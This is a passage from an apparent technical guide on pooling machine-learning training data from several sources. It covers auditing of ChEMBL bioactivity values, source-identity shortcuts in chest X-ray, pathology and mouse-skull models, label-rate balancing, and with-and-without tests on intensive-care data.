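Ki should be easier to pool than IC50 because in principle it doesn't depend on the substrate. Landrum and Riniker expected Ki values from different sources to agree better than IC50 values, but under the loose rules they were about as noisy. Under the strict rules, τ for Ki fell from 0.43 to 0.27.

Landrum and Riniker traced much of the problem to 32 assays of the enzyme human carbonic anhydrase I. The assays came from papers with the same corresponding author and had many compounds in common, but their results were sometimes inconsistent. The original papers didn't include enough information about where the data came from to explain why. Landrum and Riniker judged the variation almost certainly artificial and removed the 239 assays that had more than ten compounds in common with one assay from the group. After that, τ rose to 0.67 and the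 share of pairs more than one log unit apart fell from 32% to 25%.

The counts in the table suggest why strict matching had backfired. Removing the 239 assays reduced the compounds compared from 2,434 to 115, so those assays had supplied about 95% of the compounds left after strict matching. Their metadata matched, so they stayed in the comparison while most other pairs were excluded. Two assays can have matching descriptions and still report unreliable values. Landrum and Riniker looked for these assays because their values disagreed, so some improvement after removing them was to be expected.

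### An audit, in order

An audit can start with the checks that need only the values, then move on to those that need documents or chemistry. These first checks catch copied values and unit errors, which would otherwise distort the later comparisons.

Confusing nanomolar with micromolar shifts a value by three log units, so Kalliokoski and colleagues removed pairs of values that differed by exactly 3, 6 or 9 log units. They also removed the later of two values that were identical or within 0.02 log units, because a paper often repeats an earlier paper's result and rounds it. Such copies make two sources appear to agree when only one laboratory did the measurement.

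They then checked samples of ten pairs against the original papers. All ten pairs that differed by 3.2 log units were invalid, as were eight of the ten that differed by 2.5. At 1.1 log units, only one was clearly invalid and two were doubtful. The errors included wrong units, the wrong form of a protein, the wrong mirror image of a molecule, and cell assays recorded as tests on isolated proteins. A developer can reasonably treat a gap above 2.5 log units as a probable error, but a tenfold gap (1 log unit) is more likely to be a real difference between experiments. Close agreement doesn't prove that the data are good. Four of the ten pairs that differed by only 0.02 log units were also doubtful, one because the original paper had been retracted.

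Label columns with the same name may hold different quantities, though sometimes a simple conversion is enough to combine them. In ChEMBL, pKi values were on average 0.355 log units higher than pIC50 values for the same compound and protein, which means IC50 was about 2.3 times Ki. The Cheng–Prusoff equation gives a factor of 2 when the substrate concentration equals Km, a common laboratory setting. After correcting for the offset, Kalliokoski and colleagues could add Ki data to IC50 data without making it noisier. They advised against adding IC50 data to a Ki dataset because IC50 values vary more.

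An instrument's measurement limits also affect labels. *Transformers for molecular property prediction* reports that in one dataset on how quickly human liver extracts break down drugs, about 27% of the molecules have exactly the same value. The assay could not measure beyond that value, so the label means "at or past the limit". The same is true of about 9% of the molecules in the matching rat dataset. A model that treats these labels as exact will learn that many different molecules behave identically.

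Some databases mark inexact values with "greater than" or "less than". *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* started with 9,327 ChEMBL records for thrombin, a blood-clotting enzyme, and kept the 6,849 with exact values. Dropping the rest may change the mix of compounds, because "greater than" on an IC50 usually marks a compound too weak to measure.

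**Metadata.** The developer next lists the conditions that could change a value and compares them across sources. For example, the highest concentration a drug reaches in the blood depends on the dose and the route, because only a swallowed drug has to pass through the gut wall. ChEMBL added a separate table for such conditions in its eighteenth release, but at first filled it in only for new data. *Integrating artificial intelligence and manual curation to enhance bioassay annotations in ChEMBL* describes an effort to improve the records of 17,797 older assays using details in their free-text descriptions. *PharmaBench* used language models to extract experimental conditions from 14,401 assays before merging their results.

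Missing metadata can hide differences between assays. If two assays both lack a recorded temperature, a matching rule may treat them as the same even though one ran at 25 °C and the other at 37 °C. Requiring every field to be present and identical avoids this mistake but leaves little data. *CAPRICHO*, a tool for preparing ChEMBL data, can instead flag doubtful records and let the user decide which to drop. *AssayMatch* (2025) learns from trained models which assay descriptions are compatible.

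Comparing sources on the samples they share gives the most direct evidence, but usually covers only a small part of the data. In the thrombin data, only 627 of 5,470 combinations of compound and measurement type (11%) had more than one value and could be checked. Of those, 96 had values that differed by more than one log unit. Comparing two particular laboratories is harder still. Kalliokoski and colleagues searched all of ChEMBL for pairs of assays that had measured at least ten of the same compounds on the same protein. They found twelve pairs, but eleven had authors in common and the other was a database error.

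A small overlap also makes the estimated offset imprecise. If single IC50 values have a standard deviation of 0.68 log units, the difference between two of them has one of about 0.96. With ten shared compounds, the estimated average offset has a standard error of 0.30, so a twofold offset could easily go unnoticed. With 100, the standard error is about 0.10. Plotting one source's values against the other's helps distinguish an offset, which shifts the points to one side of the diagonal, from random error, which scatters them around it. An offset cancels out when a chemist compares two molecules within one assay. Nelen, Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) report in *Matched pairs demonstrate robustness against inter-assay variability* that such comparisons hold up better across assays than absolute values do.

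The developer should also check whether a new source shares samples with the test set. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes an automated system that searches for ways to improve models, including adding outside data. Its filter rejected a database of drug behaviour in humans because it contained 88% of the test molecules for half-life, the time the body takes to halve a drug's concentration. Training on that database would have raised the test score without showing that the model could make predictions for new molecules.

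Plotting inputs and labels separately for each source can reveal problems that don't show up in the samples the sources share. In a 2025 study of how drugs cross cell membranes, *Classifying Effluxable Versus Non-Effluxable Compounds Using a Permeability Threshold*, two-thirds of the outliers for one transport protein came from three of the 22 sources. Other sources often contradicted the results from those three, which suggests that the outliers reflected unreliable measurements rather than unusual molecules.

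*AssayInspector*, a free Python package, automates much of this check. It accompanies a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Cheminformatics* by Parrondo-Pizarro and colleagues. The user supplies a table with each molecule's structure, the property measured, its value and the source. The package summarises each source, plots the sources together, flags outliers and lists alerts and recommendations. By default, it identifies outliers by their distance from the mean in standard deviations.

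The package's examples are half-life and clearance, the rate at which the body removes a drug. Its developers found that, in public datasets on how the body handles drugs, widely used benchmarks were inconsistent with more trusted sources, and that this made models less accurate. They traced the differences to both experimental conditions and the kinds of molecules each source covered. However, in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, adding carefully chosen outside data raised the half-life score on unseen molecules by 0.08.

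Two sources can report different distributions of values even if they measured the same thing in the same way. A laboratory that works on stronger compounds will report higher potencies than others using the same assay. *The Challenges of PROTAC Permeability Prediction* (2026) describes a coverage problem in data on PROTACs, molecules that make a cell destroy a chosen protein. Models trained on an existing database failed on measurements newly extracted from papers, probably because the database covered only a narrow range of structures. Records from the same publication also tended to resemble each other, so the 87 available data points contained much less information than 87 independent ones would.

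Some records can't be checked in these ways because nobody knows who made the measurement or how. This was true of the Kaggle stroke and diabetes tables. Published papers can also leave these details unclear, as the carbonic anhydrase papers did. A developer can keep such records separate so that any effect they have on the model can be traced.

Well-documented datasets can still contain errors. In *Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies*, Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber (2026) examined 51 versions of popular benchmarks, most of them traceable to known sources. They found identical molecules with contradictory labels, and molecules that appeared in both the training and the test data. In one dataset on drug breakdown by liver cells, this overlap affected 4.95% of the data.

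### From disagreement to accuracy

An audit that finds disagreement between sources doesn't show that pooling them will lower accuracy, because random errors partly average out in a large dataset and a model may need only a rough label. Research on the hERG channel provides an example. Drugs that block this channel can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, and regulators or manufacturers have withdrawn several from the market for that reason. *Support Vector Machine model for hERG inhibitory activities* (Ogura, Sato and colleagues, 2019) combined four databases with more than 291,000 compounds and trained models to separate blockers from other compounds.

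They first trained a separate model on each database and tested it on all four. The average AUROC was 0.870 when the training and test compounds came from the same database and 0.694 when they came from different ones. They then trained one model on all four databases. It scored 0.864, 0.880, 0.846 and 0.912 on the four test sets, almost the same as the models trained on each database alone, so the drop between databases was not a good reason to keep them apart.

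The databases differed greatly in the compounds they contained. About 48% of the compounds in the ChEMBL portion were blockers, compared with 1.6% in hERGCentral, which came from mass screening of a chemical library. Ogura and colleagues attribute the poor scores on hERGCentral to the other three databases having too few inactive compounds to cover its variety. That is mainly a difference in inputs, which a flexible model can often handle. It also helped that the team removed suspect and duplicate entries, and accepted a label for a compound with conflicting results only if more than two-thirds of the reports agreed. The labels were yes or no, with a cut-off at 10 micromolar, so a twofold disagreement mattered only for compounds near the cut-off.

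Noise was more harmful in NCI-ALMANAC, a set of experiments in which American laboratories tested pairs of cancer drugs on 60 types of tumour cell. Each result is a score for how much better or worse the two drugs work together than expected from their separate effects. In *Predicting Synergism of Cancer Drug Combinations Using NCI-ALMANAC Data*, Sidorov, Naulaerts and colleagues (2019) trained separate models on data from the two largest centres, SRI International (146,147 scores) and the University of Pittsburgh (136,129 scores). The Pittsburgh models did much better despite having about 7% less data. Their median correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.641, compared with 0.368 for the SRI models. The Pittsburgh models also did better with two other algorithms.

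The two centres had no combination of drugs and cells in common, so Sidorov and colleagues could not run an overlap test on the scores. Instead, they looked at single drugs, which both centres had tested repeatedly. For one cell type, where the SRI model had a correlation of only 0.14 and the Pittsburgh model 0.65, they compared five drugs at three concentrations each. Repeated SRI measurements varied more in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For another cell type, where the models had similar correlations of 0.61 and 0.66, the measurements from the two centres varied by similar amounts. This supports measurement noise as the explanation, though the evidence covers only two cell types and five drugs.

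Each model was tested on data from its own centre, so the SRI models were also scored against noisier measurements. Even a perfect model would have had a lower correlation there. The comparison therefore doesn't show that adding the SRI data to the Pittsburgh data would do harm. To find out, a developer would have to train one model on the Pittsburgh data alone and another on both sets, then test both on the same Pittsburgh results.

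Deliberately adding contradictory labels can seriously harm a model, but at rates far above those in most datasets. Schuh and colleagues duplicated training examples and gave the copies the opposite label. When they did this to every example, AUROC fell by 0.317 on average. The highest rate of severe conflicts in the benchmarks they audited was 0.74%, so their result is little evidence of how much harm existing conflicts cause.

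Checking for overlap with the test data doesn't guarantee that an added source will help. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, eighteen outside sources passed a filter for overlap with the test molecules. Some improved predictions on unseen molecules, such as those for half-life, but data on one liver enzyme made predictions for that enzyme slightly worse. On a second group of benchmarks, the added data improved the validation score, which the system used to choose between models, but not the final test score. The filter had removed copied molecules but could not detect that the assays didn't match.

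## Checking whether the model can exploit differences between sources

A model trained on images from two hospitals may predict disease partly from which hospital took the image, even if both hospitals measured and labeled everything correctly. The hospital's identity is then a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. An overlap test won't find this problem, because every value can be correct.

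### How pooling creates a shortcut

Pooling creates this shortcut when the label is more common in one source than another and the inputs reveal the source. The link between source and label can be strong, as it is in two public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC from a Boston hospital and NIH from the US National Institutes of Health. The disease rates come from Compton and colleagues.

| Collection | Images | Pneumonia rate | With pneumonia | Without |
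| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC | 243,000 | 6.82% | 16,600 | 226,400 |
| NIH | 113,000 | 1.31% | 1,500 | 111,500 |

MIMIC supplies 68% of the pooled images but about 92% of the pneumonia cases. Suppose a model ignored the lungs and gave every MIMIC image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. Counting ties as half, its AUROC on the pooled images would be:

½ + ½·(MIMIC's share of positives − MIMIC's share of negatives) = ½ + ½·(0.92 − 0.67) ≈ 0.62

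Within either collection the same model would score 0.5, because all the images there get the same score.

A model that does examine the lungs can combine what they show with the hospital the X-ray came from. Suppose an X-ray shows a pattern that is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in other patients. By Bayes' rule, the chance of pneumonia is 42% if the image comes from MIMIC, 12% if it comes from NIH and 35% if the hospital is unknown. With a threshold of 20%, a model that recognises the hospital would flag a MIMIC patient with this pattern but not an NIH patient with the same pattern.

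Those probabilities are correct as long as each hospital's recorded disease rate is accurate and stays the same, so the shortcut can improve average accuracy. They are wrong at a new hospital with a different rate, or if the rates differ only because the hospitals label differently. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a pneumonia rate of 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% at NIH. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, but its labels also counted cases where the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

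In that study, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on a mixed test set. A neural network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on the same set, but only 0.805 among Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 among NIH's. Networks trained only on images from the hospital being tested scored 0.802 and 0.750, respectively. Pooling did almost nothing to help the network tell sick from healthy patients within a hospital, and its higher score on the mixed set came largely from comparing patients across hospitals.

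Zech and colleagues then varied the link between hospital and disease while holding everything else as constant as they could. Each training cohort included 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They tested each network on new patients from those two hospitals and on patients from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The values in the "hospital alone" column are calculated with the AUROC formula above.

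| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A stronger link raised the score at the two training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. The improvement at the training hospitals is clear, but the Indiana scores are much less certain because that test set had only 39 pneumonia cases. The margins of error for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. In the earlier experiment with the natural disease rates, the pooled network had the highest score in Indiana, 0.815, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the single-hospital networks.

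### The chest X-ray study

Compton and colleagues tested how often adding data from another hospital hurts a model. They used four collections, MIMIC, NIH, CheXpert (from Stanford) and PadChest (from Spain), with nine yes-or-no labels: seven diseases, "any of these" and "no finding". For each label, they trained a network on one collection, then on that collection plus another, and tested both networks on held-out images from the two collections. With four starting collections, three additions for each and nine labels, they made 108 comparisons. They trained each network three times from different random starting points.

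Worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. The test favoured pooling, because half of the evaluation concerned the added hospital. Cutting the combined training set to the size of the original one raised the share of declines to 51%, so some of the benefit of adding a hospital had come from having more images.

These percentages don't show that harm was systematic, because random variation would lower worst-group accuracy about half the time even if a second hospital made no real difference. The evidence for a shortcut comes from which patients the networks got wrong. If hospital A has more disease than hospital B, a model that predicts disease from the hospital will be right about A's sick patients and B's healthy ones, but wrong about the "leftover" patients, who are healthy at A or sick at B. In 37 of the 47 declines, accuracy rose for the patients the shortcut would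 get right and fell for the leftover ones. Learning to use the lungs better shouldn't lower accuracy for any group. Some of this pattern follows from the definition of a decline, though, since a comparison counts as one only if the worst group gets worse, and in 44 of the 47 the worst group was a leftover one.

For most diseases, results were also worse when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original hospital, rather than a higher one. Adding NIH, which has low rates for most of the diseases, made results worse in 59% of comparisons, while adding MIMIC did so in 33%.

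A large difference in disease rates between hospitals wasn't enough to cause harm. The rate of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, ranges from 2.51% at NIH to 17.05% at MIMIC, a wider ratio than for pneumonia. Yet adding a hospital almost always improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly, while for pneumonia it brought few improvements and many large declines. Compton and colleagues suggest that cardiomegaly is easier to see, so recognising the hospital helps a network less. Median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia. They didn't test this explanation, and differences in how the hospitals label pneumonia could also contribute.

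The networks' median accuracy in the worst group for pneumonia was 0.16, so they were wrong about most of those patients. Accuracy depends on the cut-off score for diagnosing disease, so a hospital might recover some of the missed cases by choosing its own. Average accuracy may still have risen in some cases where worst-group accuracy fell, because few patients at the low-rate hospital are sick.

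### How easily a model can recognise the source

Compton and colleagues trained other networks to identify which collection an image came from. A network could distinguish MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy using only a patch of 8 × 8 pixels at the centre of an image. A simple linear classifier could also identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal features of a network trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals absent from that network's training data. It could identify the disease with only 70–80% accuracy.

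Removing the visible clues doesn't solve this. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 images from each of the same four collections and converted them to one file format and size. They cropped each image to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where technicians' markers usually appear. A network still identified the collection about 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was just as accurate with only the heart and lung pixels, and reached 94% on images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. When they shuffled all the pixels at random, which destroys every shape, it still scored 62.5%, so the spread of brightness values alone holds considerable information about the source. Random changes to intensity and texture during training, a common way to make networks less sensitive to such details, lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.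 With the strongest combination of changes they tried, accuracy was still 96%.

The shortcut can also exist inside one hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department's with 100% accuracy. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates, 41.1% and 32.8%. A check for this shortcut may therefore need to treat each department or scanner as a separate source.

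Microscope images of tissue have the same problem. Pathologists increasingly build on foundation models, large general-purpose networks that turn an image into features for other models to use. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all the models it compared strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. An image's nearest neighbours shared its cancer type more than its centre in only one model. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises later work on 20 such models, in which performance still dropped between centres after standardising the stain colours and applying batch correction (a statistical adjustment for differences between sources).

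A network can encode the source without using it to predict the label, but some evidence connects the two. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) measured whether samples with the same biology from different centres lay closer together than samples with different biology from the same centre. Across 20 models, those that scored higher on this measure tended to lose less performance to shortcuts.

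Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, also told the four X-ray collections apart almost perfectly. They found that performance dropped sharply when a network trained on one collection was tested on another. One network had an AUROC of 0.944 on PadChest, where it was trained, and 0.646 on CheXpert. These drops can't be attributed to shortcuts alone, because the collections also differ in patients and labels, and two radiologists disagreed with many of the labels they reviewed. The experiment also did not involve pooling the collections.

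A closer parallel to the X-ray study comes from biology. Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, pooled 5,814 scans of mouse skulls from 23 studies and trained a network to separate mutant mice from normal controls. The network was right 87.2% of the time on a balanced test set, compared with 87.4% for a classifier given only the name of the study.

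Most of the controls came from studies that contained no mutants, and the network misclassified only 4% of these mice as mutants. The error rate was 68% for controls from studies that also supplied mutants, which are healthy animals from sources where the disease label is common. The test set had only 53 of these controls, but the difference in error rates is far too large to be due to chance. Among the nine studies with both kinds of mouse in the test set, AUROC was 0.729, compared with 0.927 overall.

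### Balancing the label rates

A developer can weaken the shortcut by making the label equally common in every source. Compton and colleagues did this by *undersampling*. They left the data from the hospital with the higher disease rate unchanged and randomly discarded healthy patients from the other until the rates matched. Raising NIH's pneumonia rate from 1.31% to MIMIC's 6.82% this way would require discarding about 91,000 of NIH's 113,000 images.

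Balancing helped most where adding a hospital had hurt. In 45 of those 47 comparisons, the balanced pair of hospitals gave better worst-group accuracy than the unbalanced pair, but it also beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those cases. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where adding a hospital had already helped. Across all 108 comparisons, adding a hospital hurt in 43% before balancing and in about a fifth after.

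Much of the harm from balancing comes from discarding images. When Compton and colleagues held training set size constant, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 16% of comparisons, down from about a quarter. Balancing helped most where the hospitals' disease rates differed most, so discarding images to correct a small difference probably does more harm than good.

Healthy patients also help a model rule out coincidences. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers an irrelevant yes-or-no feature that half of all patients have. The chance that all n sick patients share the same value is 2¹⁻ⁿ, or one in 16 when n is five. With many such features, some will match the disease by luck, and the model can learn only from healthy patients that these features are just as common without the disease. This matters most when a disease is very rare. In the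 NIH example, about 20,000 healthy patients would remain.

Giving rare groups more weight discards no data. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that this also works, but only if the developer stops training early enough. This fits the earlier result that source weights have no effect on a minimum-norm model once it matches every label exactly.

Balancing can also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with lost data. It removes the overall link between hospital and disease, but a feature of the image may depend on both. Suppose a mark appears on an X-ray if the patient is sick, if hospital B took the image, or both. After balancing, each hospital supplies half the images and half of its patients are sick, so there are four equally common kinds of patient:

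| Hospital | Patient | Mark on the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Healthy | No |
| A | Sick | Yes |
| B | Healthy | Yes |
| B | Sick | Yes |

Knowing the hospital no longer helps predict disease, but two of the three kinds of patient with a mark are sick, and no patient without a mark is sick. A model trained on these images will use the mark to predict disease, and it will fail wherever the mark has a different cause.

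Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, ran this experiment on handwritten digits, with a strip of red or blue noise in place of the mark. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.380 to 0.836 when the colour depended only on the source. When the colour depended on both the source and the label, as in the table, worst-group accuracy after balancing was 0.000 on test images without that dependence.

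A penalty that discouraged the network from treating the two sources differently within each label greatly improved the second result. The same penalty did harm in another version of the experiment, where an additional factor was linked to both source and label. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that developers should work out how the label, source and image affect one another before choosing a remedy. In the X-ray study, balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but nobody has shown that a feature of this kind was the cause.

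### When one source has a label to itself

Balancing isn't possible if every example from a source has the same label and no other source has that label. Chen and Tyler (2020), in *Systematic evaluation of supervised machine learning for sample origin prediction*, faced this problem in metagenomics, which studies the DNA of all the microbes in a sample. They trained models to predict where a sample came from using its mixture of microbes, and tested them on 60 samples from eight cities absent from the training data. One model used regression to predict latitude and longitude. The other was a classifier that chose one of the training cities, and they scored it by that city's coordinates.

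Fifteen training cities supplied 276 samples in a *paired-end* format, in which the machine reads 150 letters of DNA from each end of a fragment. Sacramento supplied another 18 in a *single-end* format, with 125 letters read from one end. Adding them, at 6% of the new total, raised the regression model's mean squared error 5.9-fold and the classifier's 2.7-fold.

The samples from Oslo suggest why. The classifier placed them in Stockholm, a reasonable guess, when it was trained without Sacramento, but placed all of them in Sacramento once that city was added to the training data. All the Oslo samples were also single-end, so the classifier had probably learned to associate that format with California.

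Both models were already inaccurate before the city was added. Taking the square root of the squared errors gives a typical miss of about 60 degrees for each, which rose to 147 degrees for regression and 97 for the classifier. Squaring gives great weight to large mistakes, such as placing a Norwegian sample on the American west coast. The experiment shows that a small source can do serious damage if its protocol matches that of some test cases, but only one city was added, and the size of the increase depends heavily on where that city is.

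### A practical test for shortcuts

A developer can first tabulate the label rate in each source and then compute how well the source alone predicts the label. The AUROC formula above does this for two sources. For more than two, the developer can use the average training label of each example's source as the prediction and score those predictions on the test set. This result, rather than 0.5, is the baseline for the real model's pooled AUROC. If the label rates are nearly equal, the model can gain little from identifying the source alone, though it may still gain from combining the source with other features.

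The next step is to test whether the source is recognisable by training a classifier to predict it. The classifier needs equal numbers of examples from each source, and its training and test sets should have no patients in common. Compton and colleagues trained theirs separately on sick and healthy patients, so that it could not use differences in disease rates to identify the hospital. They also checked that the method scored about 50% when all the data came from one hospital. If a source classifier does no better than guessing, that is good evidence that the inputs don't reveal the source, at least to a model of that type. A high score shows only that a shortcut is available. Source classifiers almost always score highly on chest X-rays, even for cardiomegaly, where pooling usually helped. Developers can also use a similar classifier to rank hospitals by similarity.

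To find out whether the model uses the shortcut, the developer has to count errors separately for each label within each source, then compare the pooled model with one trained on a single source. The warning sign is that the pooled model misses more cases where disease is rare and raises more false alarms where it is common, while making fewer errors on everyone else. AUROC within each source is also useful because it compares only patients from the same hospital. Both measures need enough test cases. In the mouse data, most of the studies with both kinds of mouse had only two to seven controls in the test set, too few to judge each study separately.

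A model that exploits differences between sources can still make mistakes that look sensible. Schuler and Schuler trained a second network to identify which of 16 genetic labels a mutant mouse had, and many of its errors were between related genes, as if it had learned real similarities in skull shape. But 18 of the 20 errors were between labels from the same study and the same strain of mouse. Laboratories tend to study related genes together, so a network that recognised only the study and strain would make the same errors.

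Testing a model on a source that contributed no training data can expose a shortcut that improves its scores on every test drawn from its training sources. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes models that did well on new images from their own dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on another. Such a drop can have other causes, including differences in patients and labels, so it is best interpreted together with the errors within each source.

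Schuler and Schuler also built a matched set of 924 mice, in which study, strain, sex and life stage no longer predicted whether a mouse was a mutant. A network retrained on this set had an average AUROC of 0.77–0.79 within matched groups, so some real signal probably remained, although differences between scanning sessions could also explain the result. On studies left out of training, the AUROC was only 0.63–0.65.

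Matching requires each source to contain at least two labels. For Sacramento, no analysis of the existing training data could separate the city from the sequencing format. Separating them would require paired-end samples from Sacramento or single-end samples from the other cities.

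## Testing a source before adding it

The most direct way to judge a source is to train one model with it and one without it, then compare their errors on new cases from the target. Both models need the same algorithm and equally careful tuning. A hospital can run this test on a sample of another hospital's records before paying for the rest.

### The with-and-without test

The developer first sets aside test cases from the target, keeping all of a patient's records on the same side of the split. If the records have dates, the latest patients make the most realistic test set, because the model will be used on future patients. Burkhart and colleagues tested on the latest patients at two of their three health systems. The third publishes its records with randomly shifted dates, so they split those records at random.

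Developers need a separate *validation set*, also from the target, for choices such as how heavily to penalise large coefficients or which of several sources to keep. Making these choices on the test set inflates the final score. For example, if a developer tries ten useless sources and the measured change in AUROC for each has an independent random error of about 0.02, the best of the ten will appear to raise AUROC by about 0.03.

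The table shows four training runs for a hospital with 1,500 training patients of its own. All four models face the same test patients.

| Run | Training patients | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,500 of the hospital's own | The score to beat |
| B | 1,500 own and 1,500 from the source | Against A: the effect of adding the source |
| C | 750 own and 750 from the source | Against A: whether the source's patients are worth as much as the hospital's own |
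| D | 1,500 own and 1,500 from a random mix of other sources | Against B: whether this source beats an arbitrary one |

Runs C and D are *size-matched controls*, comparison models trained on the same amount of data as another run. They separate the effect of which data the developer adds from the effect of how much. If A scores 0.80, B 0.81 and C 0.76, the source is worth adding, but data from 1,500 more of the hospital's own patients would probably help more.

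Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, used a size-matched control to test whether a difference between two training sources came from their size. The study predicted deaths in intensive care with and without inputs describing when and how often staff took measurements. These inputs helped models trained on eICU, a database covering more than 200 American hospitals, when Pike tested the models on patients from one Boston hospital. They gave no clear benefit when Pike trained models on 7,762 Boston patients and tested them on eICU. The eICU training set was much larger, so Pike cut it to 7,762 patients with the same death rate as the Boston set. The inputs still helped, so the number of patients did not explain the difference. Pike suggests that a model may need to see varied measurement practices in training.

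The developer repeats every run with several random starting points and several splits of the data. All the runs should use the same splits, so that each repeat gives its own difference between B and A.

It also helps to repeat run B with different amounts of source data, say 100, 250, 500 and 1,500 patients, and plot the error against the amount. In the earlier example of estimating a hospital average, six source readings lowered the error and 50 raised it. A single test with 50 readings would have led us to reject a source that could have helped a little.

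Whether a source helps also depends on how much target data there is. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* describes models trained on 250 to 16,000 intensive-care patients from Dresden, with and without another 55,832 from Boston, and tested on Dresden patients. Adding the Boston data helped only when there were few Dresden patients to train on. Training on Dresden patients alone became better at about 500 patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, and 4,250 for XGBoost. With 1,000 Dresden patients, adding the Boston data would therefore hurt logistic regression but help the other two models.

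The two hospitals differed in ways that more data could not fix. Models trained in Dresden and Boston learned opposite relations between death and the share of oxygen in the air a patient breathes, probably because the hospitals recorded that share differently for patients who were not on a ventilator. The experiment also gave every patient equal weight. At XGBoost's break-even point, only 7% of the pooled patients came from Dresden, so weighting the Boston data less might have kept it useful for longer.

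### Choosing the test set

A test set drawn from the pooled data measures average performance across the sources, weighted by each source's share of the pool. In the census experiment by Shen and colleagues, adding Californians to the training data made most of the models less accurate on people in South Dakota. But on a test set drawn from all the sources, the same addition raised logistic regression's accuracy from 76.8% to 78.4% and also improved gradient boosting and the neural network. Only the South Dakota result matters to someone who will use the model there.

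In *Early recognition of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury*, researchers found a similar split when they added their local hospital's records to an American database. The model became slightly worse at recognising kidney injury in the American patients and much better in the local ones, a difference that a single pooled score would have hidden.

Pooled test sets can also inflate the scores of models that rely on shortcuts, as the chest X-ray experiments showed. One mammogram result doesn't fit this pattern. When Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues added outside mammograms to both the training and test sets, the pooled models scored 0.648 to 0.653. Every outside image was abnormal, and a classifier using the same image features identified the source almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.9998. A model that had learned to call outside images abnormal should therefore have scored far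 higher. This is hard to reconcile with the team's explanation that the model learned from the added images to detect the source instead of disease.

Holding out a whole source makes sense when the target will contribute no training data, as when a company sells a finished model to new hospitals. In *leave-source-out cross-validation*, the developer trains on all sources but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until each source has served as the test set. The usual alternative, *k-fold cross-validation*, splits the pooled cases into k random parts and tests on each in turn.

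*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) compares the two methods on recordings of the heart's electrical activity. K-fold scores tend to overestimate performance at a new hospital, because every hospital appears in both the training and the test data. Leave-source-out scores tend to underestimate it slightly, because each model trains on one source fewer than the final model will. Adding folds can't correct this underestimate without more sources. Leave-source-out testing is also unsuitable for a hospital that will train on its own records, because it withholds data that the finished model would have.

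### Twelve intensive-care units

Shen and colleagues ran with-and-without tests on the twelve eICU hospitals with the most patients. Each hospital supplied 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. They used logistic regression, LightGBM and an LSTM (a neural network that reads measurements in sequence) to predict deaths in intensive care. They repeated five-fold cross-validation five times for each experiment, and the main results required training more than 28,000 models.

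In the first experiment, researchers replaced one hospital's training data with another's, which usually lowered AUROC. At hospital 338, training on hospital 199's patients instead of its own lowered AUROC by 0.04, but the same replacement at hospital 73 raised it by 0.06. Hospital 73 may have gained because its own data included so few deaths. Only 1.9% of its patients died, compared with 5–10% at other hospitals, so its 1,500 training patients would have included only about 28 deaths.

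Adding a hospital also had mixed effects. With logistic regression, adding hospital 443 raised AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Hospitals that worked well as replacements tended to work well as additions, with a correlation of 0.47 between the two changes.

Shen and colleagues then added three hospitals at a time, either the three closest to the target or the three furthest from it on a distance score. For comparison, they added the same number of patients from a mixture of all the other hospitals. The table gives the logistic regression results for hospital 199.

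| Training data | Patients | AUROC at hospital 199 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital 199 alone | 1,500 | 0.842 |
| With the three closest hospitals | 6,000 | 0.855 |
| With a mixture of the other hospitals | 6,000 | 0.842 |
| With the three furthest hospitals | 6,000 | 0.826 |

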